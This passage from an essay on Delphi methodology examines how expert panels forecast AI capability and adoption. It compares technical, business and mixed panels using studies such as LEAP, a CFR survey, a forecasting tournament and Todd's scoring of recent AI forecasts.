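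Changing an answer is often sensible. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and revise their answers after feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy, and people also changed more answers, but replacing the median and quartiles with more detailed percentiles did not improve accuracy. A panel's results look the same whether a guesser changes 2040 to 2030 after learning something about the subject from an engineer's reasons, or after learning only that 2030 is the median of the others' answers.

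Copying may also be temporary. Scheibe and colleagues suspected that anonymity let participants move their answers toward the group's while keeping their own opinions. Those who conformed most in the third round tended to be less satisfied with the results. Because the study moved quickly and participants wrote few reasons, the feedback they received from each other was mostly charts, which the researchers thought were particularly likely to force agreement.

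### Guessing in two studies of AI

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts to judge what AI test results imply about cybercrime. The experts saw five exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with a language model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25 per cent. In a modified Delphi procedure, the experts made individual estimates, discussed them briefly in one of two groups, and then gave revised estimates, with 15 minutes allowed per exercise.

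Of the twenty people invited, seven answered all the questions. The researchers removed the answers of two experts because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question, which left five complete sets. The two experts may have known a great deal about malware, but their knowledge did not bear on the question the researchers meant to ask, so their answers were in effect guesses. An online questionnaire that collected only numbers would not have included the conversations that confirmed the mistake.

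The published raw answers contain a more ordinary case. On the fourth exercise, one expert estimated 60 per cent and wrote that it looked very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". Another member of the same group gave a technical explanation for an initial estimate of 40 per cent, then raised it to 55 after the discussion. The group's remaining estimate rose from 55 to 60. The second expert may have heard a good argument or followed the group, and the numbers fit either explanation. In the other group, the two experts still taking part read the same material and both finished at 33 per cent.

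Murray and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to separate lines of reasoning. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated problems that provide little evidence about real malware, and that few people know how to use a language model well for this work. Each group moved towards an internally consistent answer, so a researcher who had recruited only one of them would have seen no sign of the other answer.

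The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a much larger survey in the spring of 2026. It had only one round, so nobody could copy a median, but it shows how a panel can end up answering outside its field. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Among the 232 people who described their background, 17 per cent worked in AI or computer science research. On a five-point scale of familiarity with technical developments in AI, 39 per cent chose the top two points and 27 per cent the bottom two. For international relations or global governance, 73 per cent chose the top two.

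In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents estimated how concentrated the most advanced AI capabilities will be in 2035, rather than what AI will be able to do. The scale ran from two or three actors able to build such systems to dozens. The answer depends partly on foreign policy, including export controls and nationalisation, and partly on a technical matter, how much computing power the best systems will need. The question was compulsory and had no "don't know" option. Respondents could say in the next question that they were not confident, but their estimate still counted.

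The answers fell into two clusters. About 46 per cent of respondents expected concentration and 54 per cent expected diffusion, while only 10 per cent gave answers between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale. The question of how coherent international governance of AI will be is closer to most respondents' work, and the answers to it formed a single cluster around 30, at the fragmented end. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split over capabilities could reflect disagreement about whether larger models will keep improving, or different ideas of what counts as diffusion. CFR preferred the first explanation in a summary published in July, which described two incompatible views of how AI will develop.

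Respondents who know little about what it costs to train a model may also have guessed, taking a side from what they have read. The published breakdown by age doesn't settle this. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, against 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over, but the older group could be less familiar with the technology or could have seen more technologies spread. Comparing respondents who rated their AI knowledge at 4 or 5 with those who rated it at 1 or 2 would be more informative, though it would still rely on self-assessment. The survey is good evidence of what foreign policy experts expect, which is what CFR set out to collect, but citing it as a technical forecast would be a mistake.

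### Guesses by technical experts, and guesses that cancel out

Technical experts guess too when the question is about adoption. An engineer asked when half of large insurers will let AI settle ordinary claims may think of software companies, which engineers know best and which took up AI early. If ten engineers and five claims managers answer, the median will almost certainly be an engineer's guess. The experts in the study by Murray and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They knew about security and AI, but they asked the organisers, among other things, how proficient the average cybercrime group is at using language models. Their estimates depended on this fact about the user's organisation.

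The argument against guessing therefore supports a technical panel only for capability questions. It supports a business panel equally strongly for adoption questions, and it is an argument against both panels for questions that combine capability and adoption.

When a panel's guesses are averaged, their individual errors tend to cancel out, but an error that all the guessers share does not. Suppose each guess equals the true year plus a shared error *b* and an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *s* years. The average of *n* guesses is then wrong by *b* plus a random error with a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 8 years, the random error is typically about 4 years with four guessers, 2 years with sixteen and 1 year with sixty-four, but *b* stays the same. If news coverage has made everybody six years too pessimistic,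 the average of sixty-four guesses will still be about six years too late. The median behaves in much the same way when the individual errors are symmetrical.

Panellists' errors can plausibly cancel out when each has different, partial experience of the same thing. Twenty controllers from different industries, each estimating how many hours large companies spend on matching invoices, will probably be wrong in different directions. Cancellation is much less plausible when a panel forecasts the year in which AI systems will manage some task, if most panellists have never built such a system and follow the same few news outlets. Even where errors do cancel, they do so best in the first round. Once panellists have seen the median, their answers are no longer independent, so fifteen answers are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence.

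Informed panellists can share an error too. The ten people who answered between 2028 and 2032 may all have relied on the same benchmark, or on the same laboratory's account of its progress. If so, a mistake in that source would shift all their dates.

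## How well technical and business people have forecast AI

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the only way to detect errors that informed panellists share. The ideal test for choosing a panel would be to ask managers and engineers the same questions about AI in companies and score both groups' forecasts against the outcomes. No study has done this. Researchers have instead compared AI experts with the general public, the heads of AI companies, and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics). Most of the AI questions with known outcomes are about capability, and much of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when AI advanced unusually fast.

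### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

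Heads of AI companies often know both the technology and the business, but their forecasting record is not a good reason to fill a Delphi panel with them. They decide what their companies build, so their forecasts are partly plans, an advantage that a chief operating officer at an insurer does not have. They also have a financial interest in high forecasts, which happened to push them in the right direction while progress was rapid, but they would have had the same interest if progress had been slow.

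The leaders fare worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, which grades four of the five settled predictions as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90 per cent of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions picked for being high-profile are a poor sample. The verdicts can also be compatible with Todd's, because a prediction that comes true eight months late counts as a miss in the ledger but a near hit under the rule of thumb. Amodei's and Altman's predictions depended on companies changing how they work, as well as on what the models could do.

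A revenue figure in one of Todd's examples needs checking. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had already reached $100 billion by July. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion widely quoted for OpenAI in September had counted the full value of sales through partners. The comparable figure was about $50 billion.

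Even after the correction, the superforecasters' forecast was too low, but perhaps by much less than it seemed. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion in September, which would make the total about $115 billion. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, so a strict comparison should reduce its figure too. If it fell by the same proportion as OpenAI's, to about $46 billion, the total would be $96 billion. The claim that the companies passed the forecast by July is therefore less certain, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of the year now looks even more likely to be too high.

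Todd, who writes about AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and so had reason to welcome this conclusion. However, Todd also reports and explains several personal forecasting errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Extending a straight line from 2 and 4 gives a forecast of 6 for the next period, but the steady trend gives 8. A computer scientist could easily make this mistake when filling in a questionnaire, though it would take only a few minutes to teach a manager to avoid it.

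The accuracy of all these forecasts also depended on whether rapid progress continued. If it had ended in mid-2025, the company leaders would have been badly wrong and the superforecasters would have looked wise. Eighteen months of rapid progress is therefore closer to one test of everyone's optimism than to dozens of separate tests of their skill.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Todd's formal forecasts were for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts who answered at least one of them were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members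 of the public.

The panel has no group of managers from companies that use AI. The institute looked for industry members among contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and about a quarter of those who took part work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The economists are probably the closest the panel has to business experts. But 79 per cent of them are professors, and the institute invited them for their research, so few have probably had to decide whether a claims department should buy an AI system.

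The four groups gave much the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and that people who work for AI companies are enthusiasts. The groups may still differ, because with 60 or 70 people in each, only a fairly large difference would reach significance. People from the leading laboratories made up 18 per cent of those the institute set out to survey but 8 per cent of those who responded, though reweighting the answers to correct for this did not change the main results.

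The differences between experts and everyone else were larger. The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the 68 forecasts, and more in 21 per cent. Superforecasters' predictions were indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 per cent, and they predicted less progress in most of the others. The table below compares some central forecasts with results so far. The expert and public figures for FrontierMath come from Murphy and colleagues, and those for the programming test come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The last two forecasts and most of the outcomes come from Todd.

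| Question | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts 75% and public 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, as measured by the research organisation METR | Most forecasters 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
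| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The 2030 questions have not formally resolved, but they concern the best score achieved by a certain date, which can't go down. On mathematics, the experts' forecasts were too low and the public's were lower still, as in Todd's ranking. The programming result is less solid than the percentages make it seem, because it comes from 15 problems and the jump to 33 per cent meant solving five of them. Todd gives a higher score, 53 per cent, for the end of 2025.

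Some forecasters did well over the same period. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the outcome was 40.7. The same respondents expected 60 per cent on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6, and their forecast for the hacking exercises in Cybench was 20 points too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that the FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Different starting points are one likely reason for the gap. Epoch AI gives a figure of 24 per cent after the release of OpenAI's o3 model, whereas Murphy and colleagues report a baseline of 19 per cent at the time of their survey. If so, the background information in a questionnaire can matter as much as the respondents' occupations.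 The forecast horizon probably mattered too, since a one-year forecast has less time to go wrong than a five-year one.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Experts missed by more on LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027. The forecast was 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and mathematicians using AI had a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

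Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public all gave very similar forecasts. Todd's forecast was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. Todd cites an earlier survey that suggests a purely technical panel would have done no better. In that survey, from December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind.

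The panel's forecasts were low partly because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award. Many of the panellists with low forecasts argued that this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible however good the AI was. If the question is read as requiring an award, the proofs of 2026 could not count until late 2028. Someone who answered 3 per cent for this reason may still have judged AI's capability well. Other panellists disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. The question therefore measured beliefs about prize committees and wording as well as about capability, so the low forecasts are weaker evidence that the panel misjudged AI than they first appear.

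In their written reasons, panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published a solution 20 months after that statement. Most panellists with low forecasts ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

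In this case, the president of the Clay institute knew the work extremely well but was wrong about when AI would do it, while a technical expert was nearly right. The president was in much the same position as a financial controller asked when AI will close the accounts. One example can't establish a rule, particularly one that stands out only in hindsight. It fits the argument for giving capability questions to technical experts, but this expert ran an AI company, and most of the computer scientists on LEAP did no better than the public.

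### The existential risk tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

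| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they gave each of these results less than a 50 per cent chance. This is the best evidence that knowing the field helps with capability questions, but the four questions are related, and three are about test scores that rose for the same underlying reasons.

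Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own domain no longer had an advantage, and their accuracy was nearly identical to that of superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. The public sample probably included some people with management experience, but the institute does not report their results separately.

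Nearly all individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions, unlike those about AI test scores, concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, much more than the gap between experts and superforecasters, but even the medians did not beat the trend rule. For a Delphi study, having several competent people on the panel may therefore matter more than which kind of competence they have, at least across a broad set of questions. A researcher can also add a trend line to the results with very little effort.

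### Forecasts of adoption

There is less evidence on forecasts of adoption, and it is mixed. Only one LEAP question in the table, on the share of work done with AI, measures use. Forecasters expected 4 per cent by the end of 2025 and the outcome was 5.7 per cent, so they underestimated use, as they had capability. But the questionnaire had shown them a baseline of 2 per cent, taken from an early version of an economics paper. Murphy and colleagues say that a later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1.

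If the true starting share was about 4 per cent, it rose by about two-fifths, whereas the forecasters had expected it to double. In that case, they underestimated the level of adoption but overestimated its growth. The range is too wide to be sure of this. Still, the question may be weak evidence that forecasters underestimated adoption, because much of the error may have been in the information they received.

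Revenue is also a rough measure of adoption, and forecasts of it were too low even after the correction to OpenAI's figures. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes unusually rapid AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's $65 billion. The scenario underestimated revenue even though, according to Todd, overall progress was only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. However, revenue doesn't show what customers do with AI, since a bank that pays for a licence for every employee adds to the total even if half of them never log in.

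Forecasts of AI's broader economic effects have been the most accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, a period that has not yet ended. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 per cent between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the recent trend continued. The outcome will be a useful test of forecasts by people who study AI against that of Amodei, whose company sells it, although it will not show how much of any slowdown AI caused.

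An older tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus showed a similar split between types of question. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but this could have been chance. A panel can therefore underestimate the technology while overestimating its effects. If the researcher asks one question that covers both, the two errors may cancel out and make the panel seem better informed than it is.

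The median LEAP expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips in the United States by the end of 2030. The public predicted 12 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one of the superforecasters expects adoption to lag because companies have to go from city to city "dealing with regulation after regulation". He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He has no special knowledge of taxis or AI, but he made the kind of point one would hope to get from a business expert. We won't know until 2030 whether it justifies a forecast of 8 per cent.

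None of these results shows that managers forecast adoption better than engineers do. The argument for giving managers the adoption questions still rests on what they know about budgets, regulators and staff, and researchers have yet to test it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Resolved forecasts would show how far to trust each method or group, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

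### Older comparisons

AI researchers had a better record before 2022, though their test may have been easier. In an earlier version of their survey, in 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers and judged them, taken together, "just right". But AI researchers later predicted that a major mathematical problem would be solved about 28 years later than it was, so accuracy on one set of milestones evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy on the next.

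The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (September 2015) is the older study closest to the subject of AI in companies. It surveyed 816 executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector about 21 "tipping points", and 45 per cent of them expected an AI machine to sit on a corporate board of directors by 2025. A majority did not expect this by then, so it is a mistake to treat the figure, which writers often quote as an example of hype, as the panel's forecast that it would happen.

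The board question is also hard to score because the answer depends on what counts as a director. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board, so if that counts, the tipping point came before the survey. If a director must have the legal duties of one, company law in most countries prevents software from qualifying, however capable it is. The survey included both executives and technical experts, but the Forum published pooled results, so the two groups can't be compared. All the respondents also came from one sector, and most of the executives sold technology, so we can learn little from their answers about executives who buy it.

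Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared experts with non-experts in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s and found that the two groups' predictions were very hard to tell apart. Many people in both groups placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the study compares the groups' predictions more than it tests their accuracy. It suggests that expertise helps little in forecasting a distant event that nobody has experienced, which is a different task from forecasting next year's invoice-processing software.

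Toby Walsh found a clear difference a few years later in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He asked experts in AI and robotics, and readers of the news website The Conversation, which occupations were at risk of automation within two decades and when computers would match people across a wide range of skills. The experts considered fewer occupations at risk and typically expected human-level performance decades later than the readers did. On LEAP, experts mostly expect more from AI than the public does, so experts are not always the more cautious group. Given how fast AI has moved since Walsh's survey, the readers may turn out to have been closer, although it is too early to score dates still in the future.

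### Specialist optimism and the recent caution of AI experts

Delphi researchers have long suspected that specialists are too optimistic. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (2004), Gunther Tichy examined the answers to Austria's national technology Delphi and found that the panellists who rated their own expertise highest were also the most optimistic about the technology in question. Tichy suggested that such people are personally involved in their subject and underestimate how hard it is to bring a technology into use and spread it. On this view, researchers should place the least trust in dates from the best-qualified engineers on a panel.

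How can that be true if AI experts have recently been too cautious? Part of the answer is that Tichy compared panellists with each other, while Todd compared forecasts with events. Specialists can be more optimistic than everybody else and still not optimistic enough. The 2022 tournament contains examples of specialist optimism turning out well and badly:

| Subject | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
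|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the four AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In all three rows the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which is consistent with Tichy's finding. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have had no better judgement than the hydrogen experts, and may just have been optimistic about a technology that then did very well.

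In Todd's ranking, too, company leaders were more optimistic than AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public. LEAP fits this pattern less well. If closeness to the technology always led to optimism, its industry staff should have predicted more progress than its economists, but there was no noticeable difference. However, AI is a broad field, and most computer scientists on the panel do not build the largest models. On questions about those models, they may be more like well-informed people from a nearby field than the top specialists Tichy had in mind.

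The type of question explains some of the remaining disagreement between findings. Tichy's specialists misjudged adoption because they overlooked obstacles to putting a technology to use. The clearest recent errors by AI experts are about capability, and test scores don't depend on companies' purchasing decisions. The climate questions were partly about adoption too, since the amount of carbon captured depends on how many plants people pay to build. An AI engineer could therefore be too cautious about when a system will be able to reconcile accounts and too optimistic about when large firms will let it, so both findings could be correct.

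Adjusting forecasts by a fixed number of years to correct for a panellist's background is therefore risky. A researcher who had read Tichy and added three years to every technical expert's date in 2025 would have made most of their capability forecasts less accurate. The same adjustment might have improved their adoption forecasts, but no one has the scored forecasts needed to tell whether three years is the right amount.

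## Choosing a technical panel, a business panel, a mixed panel or separate panels

Nobody can yet say how far to correct a forecast for its panelists' backgrounds, so the researcher has to deal with background when designing the panel. The five main options are an all-technical panel, an all-business panel, a mixed panel, separate panels run at the same time, and sequential panels, in which a technical panel forecasts capability and a business panel then starts from that forecast.

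Published Delphi studies of AI have used most of these designs, but few in a pure form. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care, manufacturing and general AI capabilities. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues write in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) that most Delphi studies of AI concern its use in a particular sector. A researcher asking about AI in pathology or car factories will naturally look for pathologists or car makers, which may be why all-technical panels are harder to find than business or mixed ones.

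### Technical panels

The OECD's group of computer scientists is the clearest example of a technical panel, although it mostly judged the AI that existed at the time. A technical panel suits questions about whether a system can do a defined task, how reliably, and which unsolved research problem stands in the way. It is fairly simple to run because the panellists share a vocabulary. Preparing it takes more work because the organisers need a description of the task from people who do it, and panellists whose specialism matches the task.

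A technical panel is likely to do worse when the answer depends on the people who will use the system. Sudarshan and Seeber (2024), in *Unmasking Biases and Mapping the Landscape of AI Adoption*, asked practitioners and researchers to rank the factors that make the adoption of AI tools succeed or fail. The practitioners on their panel for AI in innovation all worked in software development. They ranked users' knowledge of AI 15th of 16 success factors, and 13th after seeing the panel's average ranks, while the researchers ranked it 4th both times. On the panel for marketing, finance and human resources, practitioners ranked it 3rd and then 4th of six.

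Sudarshan and Seeber think a background in software may explain the low ranking, and suggest adding practitioners from business. People who develop software rarely have to explain to colleagues what it does, so they could easily overlook this obstacle in an insurer's claims department. But the evidence is limited, because each panel began with only six members. The published agreement score for the innovation practitioners was a perfect 1 even before they saw anyone else's ranks. Two people ranking 16 factors independently would almost never agree perfectly, so that panel may have had only one practitioner.

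The most likely mistake with a technical panel is to read its forecast of what AI will be able to do as a forecast of what businesses will do. If the panel gives a median date for when AI will be able to settle ordinary insurance claims, a headline writer can easily report it as the date when insurers will stop employing claims handlers.

### Business panels

*The Expectations of Project Managers from Artificial Intelligence* (Holzmann, Zitter and Peshkess, 2022) reports a Delphi study of how AI might affect project management. A business panel measures managers' expectations, which matter even when they are wrong because managers act on them. If the heads of a construction firm expect AI to draw up project schedules within three years, they may stop training schedulers now. But these expectations are weak evidence of what AI systems will be able to do.

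Tuomi and Vuori selected their Finnish panel with a matrix that crossed seniority with type of organisation. Thirty-four people answered the first questionnaire, 33 took part in workshops that formed the second round, and 25 answered the last questionnaire. The panel included researchers and people with engineering degrees as well as business people, but the matrix had no place reserved for people who build AI systems.

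The panel thought AI was unlikely to fully replace human leadership in knowledge-intensive organisations by 2035. It described three futures that could coexist. In the first, organisations delegate too much to opaque systems and nobody knows who is accountable. In the second, algorithms support strategic work but people keep formal authority. In the third and most optimistic, AI takes over certain leadership tasks. The panel was well placed to judge accountability, legal responsibility and regulation, which matter in all three. It had much less reason to know how reliable AI will be by 2035, which affects how many leadership tasks AI could take over just as much.

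Business panellists may also have an interest in the answer. A manager who says that AI won't replace managers may be right, but probably also wants it to be true. Tuomi and Vuori asked about desirability as well as probability, which helps to separate the two. For the statement about giving AI a vote, the median desirability rating was −1, a point lower than the median for probability, and the answers covered every combination of likely or unlikely with desirable or undesirable. So at least some panellists were willing to rate an outcome they disliked as probable. Noponen avoided this problem by asking technical people about managers' work.

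Another drawback of the design is that workshop participants are not anonymous to each other. The workshops give busy managers a reason to take part and let them debate properly, but in a small country, a middle manager could easily be at the same table as a former or future boss.

### Mixed panels

A mixed panel lets engineers and managers correct each other if the researcher shares their reasons with the panel and lets everyone answer again. Of four recent mixed panels on AI, only one did both in full.

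Volkmar, Fischer and Reinecke (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, recruited 39 people to discuss AI in marketing: 14 from technology, 10 from management consulting, 9 from marketing and 6 from research. All of them needed in-depth knowledge of AI, and at least two technology experts had to cover each of the AI technologies in the study. The panel was therefore well informed but less typical, because its marketers were much closer to being experts in both fields than the average marketing director is.

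Volkmar and colleagues drew 30 statements from interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with the panellists. Of the 34 people invited back, 25 rated the statements from 1 to 7 and gave reasons. By the study's criteria, they agreed on 17. For example, 91 per cent gave a rating of 5 or higher to the statement that online marketing can be automated because it is technically feasible. The panellists' comments produced 22 further statements, including one that some areas of online marketing can be automated but others require human creativity. This statement is more useful than the original, and it is the kind of qualification one would hope to get from mixing backgrounds. However, the panel never rated it, and nobody could revise a rating after reading the comments. The published results give one average per statement for the whole panel, so they do not show whether technologists and marketers disagreed.

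The Ipsos study for the UK government had a similar structure. Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, report hour-long interviews with 22 AI specialists, chosen for their range of skills and perspectives, then a single survey, which 18 of them answered. The experts came from organisations including universities, technology and telecommunications companies, banks, drug companies, unions and professional societies. The interviews produced a good list of issues, along with disagreements that warrant another round.

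Clemence and colleagues write that office workers will increasingly need to know how to write prompts (instructions for a language model). One panellist from professional services thought demand for specialist prompt engineers was already dwindling because the models and their interfaces were improving. A technical expert could have said whether this argument about the models' capability was right. There was no second survey, so nobody could find out whether the argument would change anyone's mind.

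Ojanen and colleagues used a policy Delphi to study the future of AI governance in Europe. This version of the method aims to bring out the arguments for different policies rather than reach consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people who had shown expertise in digital or AI policy, for instance by publishing on it or working in the relevant part of the European Commission. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second.

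| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 5 | 5 |
| Academics in AI governance, law and ethics | 8 | 6 |
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 |

The panel had so few people from industry that it was barely mixed. It was also almost entirely non-technical, since the academics were experts in governance, law and ethics. In the second round, 80 per cent of the panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues say the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in regulation and industrial policy. They think it had less effect on their finding that enforcement matters more than how the law is drafted, because companies want legal certainty too. This is plausible, but one industry respondent is too few to confirm it.

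The published percentages allow a rough test of how much the missing companies could matter. The first questionnaire asked whether EU regulation would hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere. Of the 22 panellists, three thought this very unlikely, seven thought it unlikely, eight were neutral, three thought it likely and one thought it very likely. Ojanen and colleagues record a low level of consensus on "neutral to unlikely" because more than 60 per cent of the panel (15 people) chose one of those two answers.

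Suppose six more people from industry had taken part, enough to match the eight academics, and all six had answered "likely". Then 17 out of 28 panellists, or 61 per cent, would have chosen "neutral" or "likely", and only 54 per cent "neutral" or "unlikely". By the same rule, the consensus would have become "neutral to likely", even though none of the original panellists had changed their answer. The six might not all have agreed, but a mixed panel's result depends on how many people of each background accept the invitation.

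Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual procedure between rounds. They gave panellists only general findings from the first round, asked new questions in the second, and admitted seven people who had not answered the first. This suited their aim of collecting policy options but prevented panellists from reconsidering their original estimates.

### Letting panellists answer only what they know

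The mixed panel that used full feedback was also by far the largest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, in which 272 people from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They answered three questionnaires between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw charts of everybody's ratings and the written reasons behind them, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

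People rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, which is the study's most useful feature for a researcher with a mixed panel. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and several questions had a "Don't know" option. Letting people skip what they don't know addresses the dilution that Gordon and Helmer complained of. In a study of AI in companies, engineers could answer the capability questions and managers the adoption questions, while both groups read all the reasons.

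The approach has two weaknesses. It relies on panellists to judge their own knowledge, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. But overreliance on AI ranked only 20th out of 24 when people who knew the subject rated its severity, and 8th when the whole panel named the risks that concerned them most. The questions differed, so this does not show that specialists are less worried than others, but it does show that the ranking can change considerably when everybody answers.

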